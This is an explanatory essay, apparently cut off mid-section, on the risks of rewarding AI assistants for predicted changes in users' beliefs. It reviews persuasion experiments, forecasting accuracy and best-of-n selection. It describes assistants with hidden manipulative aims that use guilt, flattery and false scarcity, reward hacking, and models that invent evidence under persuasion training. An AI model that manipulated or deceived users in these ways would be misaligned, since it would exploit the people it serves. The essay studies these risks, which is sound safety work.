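# The risks of training AI assistants on predictions of how they change users' beliefs

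## What it means to predict an assistant's effect on a user's beliefs

An AI assistant is a language model trained to converse with people and help them. People ask assistants about money, health, work and relationships, and some come away believing a claim more or less strongly than before. Researchers measure that change by asking people before and after the conversation how strongly they agree with the claim. They have also begun asking language models to predict the change from the text of the conversation.

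A developer could use predictions of how a reply will change a user's beliefs to protect users. The assistant might hold back a reply that would change the user's beliefs too much, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. But training can increase the predicted change as easily as reduce it. Training that rewards an assistant for changing beliefs favours whatever changes them, including made-up facts and emotional pressure.

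### How developers train an assistant

Developers start with a model that can already continue a piece of text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes three stages of further training (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first stage, people write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. But expert writing is expensive, and no set of examples covers everything users ask. So in the second stage, people compare responses instead of writing them, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a score. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers the first as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a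 probability of 0.5, and a large gap gives one close to 0 or 1.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant tries out responses, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The procedure usually also penalizes the assistant for drifting far from its state before this stage. Developers base the reward on human choices because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with games, where winning or losing supplies the reward.

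A reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the assistant toward responses where the approximation fails. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that in reward hacking, the measured reward usually keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. The problem gets worse as the assistant's output moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching critiques by humans. When the score was recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, the model produced too many critiques. Under a revised score, it eventually repeated one critique over and over. The reward for matching rose while the reward for the final outcome fell,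 and the researchers had to add an instruction to check for repetition. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a model may also learn to please human evaluators instead of doing the task.

### Measuring a belief shift and forecasting one

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people put everyday questions to an assistant that, in most conditions, was pursuing a hidden aim. One of the questions was "Should I start investing?" The researchers paired it with a statement that a seller of financial products might like the user to accept: "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial." Before the conversation each participant set a slider between 0 (definitely false) and 100 (definitely true). After five to ten exchanges the participant set it again. With b₀ for the first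 rating and b₁ for the second, the belief shift is

d = b₁ − b₀

A user who starts at 40 and finishes at 58 has a belief shift of +18. The sign depends on how the researchers word the statement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses statements that match its agent's hidden objective, so a positive shift means the user moved toward that objective.

People can move sliders for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as second thoughts or an unsteady hand. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, account for this by comparing the average final opinion of people whom a model tried to persuade with that of a control group who had no such conversation. A single user has no control group, so one person's d mixes the effect of the conversation with noise. The value of d also doesn't show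 whether the user changed sides. A user who goes from 45 to 55 crosses the midpoint with a shift of only 10, while one who goes from 60 to 90 shifts by 30 but only becomes more confident in the same view. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts flipped and strengthened beliefs separately.

A forecaster is any model that estimates d, and d̂ ("d-hat") is its estimate. Shen and colleagues gave their forecasters the statement, the person's first rating and the complete conversation, and asked for a few sentences of reasoning followed by a single whole number, the predicted second rating. Subtracting b₀ from that number gives d̂. This works for a conversation that is already over. To be of use before the user reads a reply, the forecaster has to work from less:

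d̂ = f(h, y, b₀)

where h is the dialogue so far, y is a candidate reply that the assistant has drafted but not sent, and b₀ is the starting belief. Outside an experiment there is no slider, so something has to infer b₀ from what the user has written. Somebody also has to decide which belief to track. The user in the example asked whether to start investing and never mentioned high-risk investments; the researchers chose that statement because they knew where the hidden aim pointed. And even with these things supplied, current forecasts agree only moderately with the shifts that people report.

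### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by openly giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. Simon (2026) draws a similar boundary in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Suppose a user is about to put their emergency savings into one volatile share. The assistant replies that recovering from a 50 per cent fall requires a 100 per cent gain, and that the user may need the money before the share recovers. The user can check the arithmetic and still decide that the risk is worth it.

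*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors use "persuasion" only for this open kind of influence, while others also use it for manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider sense and calls the open kind "rational persuasion". The narrower sense is more convenient for discussing the contrast between persuasion and manipulation.

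Manipulation is influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness, and so bypasses the person's own reasoning. Suppose the seller of a high-risk fund has set up an assistant to promote it, and a user mentions feeling left behind by their friends. The assistant answers that people the user's age are already buying in and that those who hesitate tend to regret it. Both claims may be true, but the reply still works through the fear of missing out, and the user doesn't know that the assistant is promoting a fund.

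The "or" in that definition hides a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses at length. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. This fits misdirection but excludes guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss but which most people would still call manipulative. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging but excludes misdirection. Joining the two definitions with an "or" covers more of the clear cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. An appeal to emotion isn't enough to make something manipulation either, since a graphic warning about smoking appeals to emotion and few people would call it manipulation.

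Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief in someone, and it does not require a false statement. For example, an assistant might tell a user that a fund has never had a losing year but omit that the fund opened eight months ago. The statement is true, but the user now believes that the fund has a long and safe record. If the user had already believed this and the assistant had intentionally sustained the belief, most of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* would also count that as deception.

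Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Many hold that it does, and use "mislead" for the accidental cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) takes intention to be part of the common understanding of deception, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The intention requirement is hard to apply to an assistant because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) drops the requirement. Under its definition, a system deceives if it shows regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and that come from optimising for something other than the truth.

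Manipulation raises the same problem. The encyclopedia's entry on it describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests notifications and page layouts and keeps the ones that increase purchases or votes. The algorithm has no intentions, but it may well settle on techniques that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One can say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or that a careless designer is at fault. It makes little difference to the user which of these is right, and an assistant in training is in much the same position as the algorithm.

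### Why the size of the shift does not settle which it was

The user with the emergency savings might begin at 70 on the high-risk statement and drop to 30 after seeing the arithmetic about losses, a shift of −40. Another user might also begin at 70, hear that everyone else is buying in, and end at 75. The honest reply moved its user eight times as far, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether a reply was manipulative. The direction doesn't show this either, because an assistant can use guilt to drive someone away from risky investments as well as towards them. Shen and colleagues ran conditions like this, where the agent had a benevolent hidden aim and the same manipulative tactics available.

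Their data support the same conclusion. They compared nine scores from earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive text with the size of the belief shift. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, and the ninth, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14. This evidence is limited because the detectors may be poor. When Smith and colleagues tried a language-model classifier on manipulative replies, it hardly agreed with human annotators. But the conceptual point does not depend on the detectors, because the shift d describes where a belief ended up, while the three definitions concern how it got there or whether it is true.

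Real conversations also mix the kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. If the client leaves more enthusiastic about exercise, a single d measures the combined effect of the evidence and the shame, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

### Four uses for the same forecast

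Now let the user who asks "Should I start investing?" start at 40. The assistant drafts two replies. The first is enthusiastic about a volatile fund; the reward model gives it 7 for helpfulness and the forecaster expects the user to end at 58, so d̂ = +18. The second is a plainer account of savings, risk and time, with a helpfulness score of 6 and d̂ = +2. (The figures are invented.) A developer could put d̂ to work in any of these ways:

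| Use of the forecast | Rule | What happens to the two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on what the assistant says | Send a reply only if the size of d̂ is 10 or less | The assistant drops the first draft and sends the second |
| Flag for a reviewer | Send the reply, and alert a reviewer if the size of d̂ exceeds 10 | The first draft goes out, and a person looks at the conversation |
| Penalty in the reward | Reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × size of d̂ | 5.2 for the first and 5.8 for the second, so training favours the second |
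| The reward itself | Reward = d̂ | 18 for the first and 2 for the second, so training favours the first |

The case in the last row is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict belief change at each turn of a political conversation, had the assistant generate at least twelve candidate replies, and sent the one with the highest predicted change. They didn't retrain the assistant on these predictions, but their procedure still favored the replies predicted to change beliefs most.

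The rows differ mostly in how much optimization pressure they put on the forecast. When a limit or flag is applied to an unchanged assistant, the forecaster still makes mistakes, but nothing steers the assistant toward them. Training with a penalty can do so, because the assistant can lower d̂ either by moving users less or by producing replies whose effect the forecaster underestimates. Limits and flags can also create this pressure, though less of it, if the assistant redrafts until a reply passes the limit or a developer later trains it on the reviewers' flags.

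Even a perfect forecaster would leave some problems. If it were used to block any reply that would move a user's belief by more than 10 points, it would block an honest reply that moved the user by 40. If its forecast were used as the reward, training would reward fear and flattery as much as evidence for the same change in belief. Each use therefore has to be judged both when the forecast is right and when it is wrong and the assistant's training has been exploiting the error. The central question is which of the four uses stay safe when the forecast is imperfect and training optimizes hard against it.

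## How large the effects are and how well models forecast them

A chatbot instructed to argue for a political position can shift people's agreement with it by more than ten points on a 100-point scale in 15 minutes. Covert persuasion seems to have a much smaller effect when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Small shifts are harder to forecast because people's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

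### A single persuasive conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Discussions in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effect is the difference in final agreement between each of the other groups and the control group.

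| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average of the first two experiments. The canvassers took part in the third, where the AI beat them by 5.9 points.

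All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they still fell 4.1 points short of the AI.

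The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. Selecting replies by belief shift alone would therefore do little to favour true claims.

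In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

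### Eight weeks of ordinary use

These participants had agreed to be in a study and discussed whatever topic the researchers gave them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service with the usual consumer features and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks to get used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

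The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how much people's attitudes vary around the average.) On the study's five-point scale, attitudes moved by 0.05 and 0.49 points, or roughly 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of the open conversation was about as large as one would expect from the UK experiments. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion changed it by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

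The effect was small partly because the assistant had few openings to raise basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The assistant still brought the subject up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

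Rarity is only part of the explanation. The researchers estimated the effect on people who did receive the argument at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet their attitudes moved no further. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the covert group also noticed something, since they rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

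Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has started, and such conversations seldom arise spontaneously. The UK researchers partly agree, writing that long text conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

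But the field experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers told the assistant to mention basic income in passing, and at most once in a relevant session. They changed only the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and did not train it to persuade. An assistant trained to maximise belief shift would have neither limitation. In a side experiment, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to favour social media. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, more than in the field experiment, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

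### Political attitudes and personal decisions

The argument that an assistant lacks openings to raise a subject is weaker for personal advice. Someone who asks whether to start investing has already raised it, so an assistant with a hidden aim doesn't have to wait for an opening. In the field experiment, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 per cent of conversations, compared with about 0.7 per cent for the 2026 midterm elections. People may also hold their views less firmly on a decision they are still making than on a policy that parties have argued over for years.

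Users may also defer to the assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites earlier findings that people expect AI to be more objective than humans, which makes it easier for AI to influence them. In the paper's own experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision they were unsure about. Those who believed they were talking to an AI were more inclined to treat their conversation partner as an oracle than those who believed they were talking to a person.

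How far people move depends on the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students discussed quiz-type questions with an assistant, and their confidence moved 43 to 46 points towards its position. That shift is around three times the AI's effect on policy views, although answering a quiz question is very different from making a decision about one's savings. An assistant with a poor record was about as persuasive as one with a good record.

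For everyday advice, the most direct evidence comes from two studies of assistants with hidden aims. Shen and colleagues found that a harmful hidden aim about doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. Smith and colleagues gave 488 people an assistant with a harmful aim and showed some of them notices that exposed its tactics. Those who saw the notices moved 78 per cent less towards the assistant's objective. Only the notices differed between the groups, so much of the movement among the others probably came from the assistant's influence rather than random changes in their ratings.

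But these were also paid conversations set up by researchers, and nobody seems to have run a comparable field experiment on personal advice. The field result is good evidence that covert persuasion on a single political issue has small effects, but weak evidence about advice on money, health or relationships.

### Forecasting belief shifts in the PUPPET study

Shen and colleagues also provide the closest test of whether models can forecast these shifts. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains one conversation from each of 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain. The adviser was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions. The adviser had a harmful hidden aim, a prosocial hidden aim or no hidden aim, and its replies were either tailored to the participant's profile or generic.

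The harmful aims included making the user dependent on the assistant, promoting work at the expense of wellbeing, extracting personal data and selling products. Each had a prosocial counterpart. For example, one adviser might present itself as a lonely user's only source of support, while another offered support and encouraged independence. Both advisers' instructions included manipulative tactics such as flattery, guilt, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

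Participants' ratings shifted by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. A repeat with 115 people and a different adviser, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found an average of 15.8. These averages include conversations with no hidden aim and ordinary variation in people's ratings, so they don't measure the effect of manipulation alone. The median shift was near zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, because some people moved a long way while many hardly moved.

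The output of existing manipulation detectors barely correlated with the size of these shifts, so the researchers asked four models to forecast the shifts from the finished conversations. The last column of the table gives the correlation between forecast and actual shifts when the models also had a profile of the person.

| Forecaster | Correlation (r) | Typical error (points) | Average bias (points) | r with user profile |
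|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 | 0.42 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. The average miss, without squaring, was 14 to 17 points. A negative bias means the model's forecasts were too low on average, as GPT-4o's were. Llama's and Gemini's were too high, and DeepSeek's showed no clear bias without the profiles but were slightly too low with them.

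The correlation r measures how closely forecasts and actual shifts rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in actual shifts that a straight line fitted to the forecasts accounts for. For GPT-4o, r is 0.46 and its square is about 0.21, so the forecasts account for about a fifth of the variation. Some of the rest is probably impossible to forecast, because nothing in a transcript shows how consistently someone will place a slider.

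Correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are the right size. If every forecast were twice as large, r would stay the same and the errors would grow. A forecaster that predicted the average shift for everyone would have a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the shifts. GPT-4o's error is 20. Llama's correlation is the second best of the four, so its forecasts contain information about who will move more, but taken at face value they have an error of 21.9, hardly better than predicting the average.

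Forecast error matters for any rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose a forecaster expects a shift of +2 points for one user and +18 for another, as with the two drafts in the investing example. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the first user still has about a 62 per cent chance of moving by more than ten points in either direction, and the second has about a 74 per cent chance. A developer who used these forecasts to flag individual conversations would raise many false alarms and miss many real shifts.

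Averages over many conversations are more dependable because individual errors partly cancel. Over 1,000 conversations, a random error of 20 points shrinks to about 0.6, but bias doesn't shrink. Llama's bias of +2.8 points is more than twice the shift of about one point that covert persuasion produced in the field experiment. Llama couldn't reliably detect an effect that small unless its bias was the same for each assistant being compared.

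The profiles included age, income, personality, moral values and attitudes to AI. Only DeepSeek's forecasts clearly improved with this information, which apparently adds little once a forecaster has the person's starting belief and everything they wrote in the conversation.

The kind of influence may matter more. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the adviser had a harmful aim and tailored its replies to the user. When the aim was prosocial and the replies were tailored, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious pressure is easier to forecast than subtle influence. That would be a problem, because reviewers most need help with influence that is hard to see. The evidence is tentative, since the size of the errors did not differ reliably between conditions for three of the four models.

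PUPPET also measures belief only at the beginning and end of a conversation, whereas a forecaster that checks a draft reply has to estimate the effect of one message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out that before-and-after ratings don't show where in a conversation a belief changed, so it uses ratings collected during the conversations.

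### Tests with newer models

The four forecasters are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the PUPPET test with current models. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It asked 391 people in Britain for their views on basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted each person's new view on a five-point scale from the same comments, the person's starting view and a profile.

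Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the six models, with an average error of 0.64 points on the five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 missed by 0.68 points on average and GPT-5.2 by 0.73. An error of 0.64 points is about 16 per cent of the scale's length, similar to the average errors of 14 to 17 points out of 100 in PUPPET. The comparison is rough, because reading comments is different from talking to an assistant and a five-point scale is coarse, but it gives no sign of a large improvement. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, did about as well as GPT-5.2.

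The models predicted frequent small changes, while people often kept their original view and sometimes changed it a lot. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and the profiles did not consistently help. When Pohl and colleagues withheld the starting views, the models could not predict the final ones at all. This matters in live use, where a forecaster has to guess the starting belief from what the user has written.

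Two other papers found similar results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether a single argument would change their view. Their answers agreed only slightly with those of people who had read the argument, and some models were too resistant while others were too receptive. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the highest correlation between any model's initial beliefs and those of human participants was 0.31.

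### Whether a model forecasts its own effect better

An assistant might forecast its own influence better than an outside model could, since it may have information about how it tends to behave that the outside model lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested a simpler version of this idea. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number they produced would be even or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second on examples of the first model's behaviour. If both relied only on the examples, the first model should have no consistent advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

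Llama 70B predicted its own answers with an accuracy advantage of 17 per cent over GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. But before training, the models did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and after training GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 49 per cent of the time. The models were also poor at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks.

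A persuasive conversation is a long output, and the user writes half of it. Forecasting its effect involves predicting what the assistant will say and how the user will respond. A model's self-knowledge could help it predict its own messages, but there is no obvious reason it would help predict the user's. In PUPPET, the forecaster read a finished conversation, so it did not have to predict what the assistant would say.

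It is unknown whether an assistant can forecast its own influence better than an outside model can. GPT-4o was both the adviser and the best forecaster in PUPPET, but its lead over Llama was small, and it may be a better forecaster in general. Testing for self-knowledge would require at least two advisers, with each model forecasting the effects of its own conversations and of the other's. Nobody appears to have published such a test for persuasion.

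### How far simulated users match people

Measuring belief shifts in people is slow and expensive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* used 56,283 conversations to build its reward model. A cheaper method is to use a simulated user, a model that plays a person during training or testing. It can report a belief after every reply, but its reports are useful only if it responds as people do.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, try to make simulated people more realistic by giving them explicit rules for changing their beliefs. One of the rules, which the economist David Grether proposed, can be written for a yes-or-no question as

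new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. A β below 1 describes someone who underreacts to evidence. Suppose a judge puts the chance of guilt at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50 per cent. With β = 0.5, the judge treats the evidence as only twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, and arrives at 33 per cent.

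Large models could follow such rules fairly well from a written instruction. Small models needed training, which brought their beliefs 26.5 per cent closer to the answer the equation gives. This tested only how well the models followed an equation, and real people may follow a different one. To compare the models with human decisions, Cheng and colleagues used trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. They estimated α and β from judges' verdicts and gave them to the models. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 per cent more often with these numbers than with a written description of a character. The result is encouraging, but judges in historical courts are poor stand-ins for people who ask a chatbot for advice, and the study did not check its simulations against live users.

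Studies comparing simulated users with real ones have found large differences. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people, in which many simulators were too polite and forgiving. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulators could not represent people who were losing interest. A simulator with this fault would not show people leaving in response to pushy persuasion, which is one of its main drawbacks. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

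Recent models haven't closed the gap between simulated and real users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol passed a naturalness test in only 10.2 per cent of cases when instructed to act as a user. A simulator trained for the purpose did much better, but still scored 28 points below real conversations.

For forecasting belief shifts, a simulated user's manners matter less than whether it responds to changes in the assistant's behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) makes this distinction. A simulator may disagree with the assistant as often as people do on average, yet fail to disagree more when the assistant starts challenging the user's beliefs. Such a simulator can't help choose between two replies, because that choice depends on the difference in their effects. There is some evidence that simulators have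 this fault. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same comparison with simulated users and with people, and the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people.

Automated tests of persuasion, many of which use a simulated listener, also give conflicting results about which assistants are persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) applied nine published tests to the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Some models refused tasks, mostly manipulative ones, and so scored zero on them, which lowered the agreement between the tests by about a quarter.

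## What happens when predicted belief change is the reward

A developer who wants an assistant to change beliefs as much as possible can use a forecaster to pick the most persuasive of several drafts, or train the assistant to write more persuasive drafts. When researchers picked among drafts, political chatbots became somewhat more persuasive and slightly less accurate. When researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models to convince a simulated juror, the models began inventing several pieces of evidence per trial.

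### Picking the most persuasive draft

Hackenburg and colleagues started with 56,283 conversations in which an AI had argued for a political position and people had rated their agreement before and after. They made a training example from the conversation up to each turn, so a seven-turn conversation supplied seven examples. They trained GPT-4o to predict from each example how far the person's agreement would shift by the end of the conversation. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation afterwards. They needed only the first prediction and added the others to keep the model from fitting accidental details of the training data.

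After each message from a participant in a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the final experiment. The resulting reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

The researchers first tried this with two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Without selection, these models moved people by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, and selection added 2.32 points. With selection, the smaller model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, where selection added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8 points. In one of the two experiments with these models, selection added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform candidates, so the reward model has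 smaller differences to select on.

They also think their procedure underestimates what selection can do. All the candidates in a conversation followed the same instructions, such as to tell stories or argue from facts, so the reward model could not select a better strategy.

Personalisation helped little, adding 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point, including one that gave the reward model each participant's age, politics and stated reasons for their view. The selected replies therefore seem to persuade people in general.

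A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. That figure comes from conversations without selection, so it doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from selection lasts as long.

### Why a weak forecaster still selects well

A forecaster can be poor at predicting how far one person will move and still be useful for choosing between replies. Suppose that 12 candidate replies differ in their true effect on a user, with a standard deviation of s points, and that the forecaster's scores correlate with the true effects at r. If both follow bell curves, a reply that scores z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, r × s × z points above average. The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so

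expected gain from the best of 12 ≈ 1.63 × r × s

The best forecaster in the PUPPET study had r = 0.46. If we assume the spread s is 2 points, the gain is 1.63 × 0.46 × 2, or 1.5 points per turn. With a perfect forecaster, it would be 3.3 points. The PUPPET forecaster accounts for about a fifth of the variation in belief shifts, but using it would give nearly half of the possible gain because the gain is proportional to r, not r². Increasing the number of candidates from 12 to 20 raises the 1.63 to 1.87, which adds only about 0.2 points to the gain.

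The example probably overstates the gain. PUPPET's correlation comes from comparing different people after different conversations, and ranking 12 drafts for the same person is probably harder. Conversations in the political experiments averaged seven turns, so a gain of 1.5 points per turn would add up to more than ten points. The researchers measured a gain of 2.32 points for the whole conversation, or about 0.33 per turn if the gains simply add up. A correlation of only 0.1 would produce that if the spread were 2 points. The data don't separate spread from correlation, so the true spread may have been smaller and the correlation higher. This rather weak selection still increased the open models' persuasive effect by almost a third.

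### The loss of accuracy

Selection also led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The reward model's training did not include any scores for accuracy.

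Inaccuracy seems more likely to be a by-product than a sign that the reward model had learned that false claims persuade better. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Compared with an instruction to argue from facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points but did not increase persuasion (the estimate was a fall of 0.73 points, which is within the range of chance). Across all the experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that people respond to the number of claims, as in the comparison with elite debaters, and that a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

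The test with made-up evidence could have missed a small advantage from lying, because the instruction to fabricate changed the share of false claims so little. Even if the by-product explanation is right, selecting for persuasion still gives users more false claims. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Such conversations contained roughly seven inaccurate claims each (30 per cent of 22.5 checkable claims), compared with about one in the average condition (16 per cent of 5.6).

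Developers can also produce this trade-off without a persuasion reward. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Both differences were larger than those the researchers produced with their reward model. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the differences probably come from OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public.

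### An attempt that added nothing

Preference optimisation changes the assistant itself, rather than selecting among its drafts. It uses pairs of responses and adjusts the model to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

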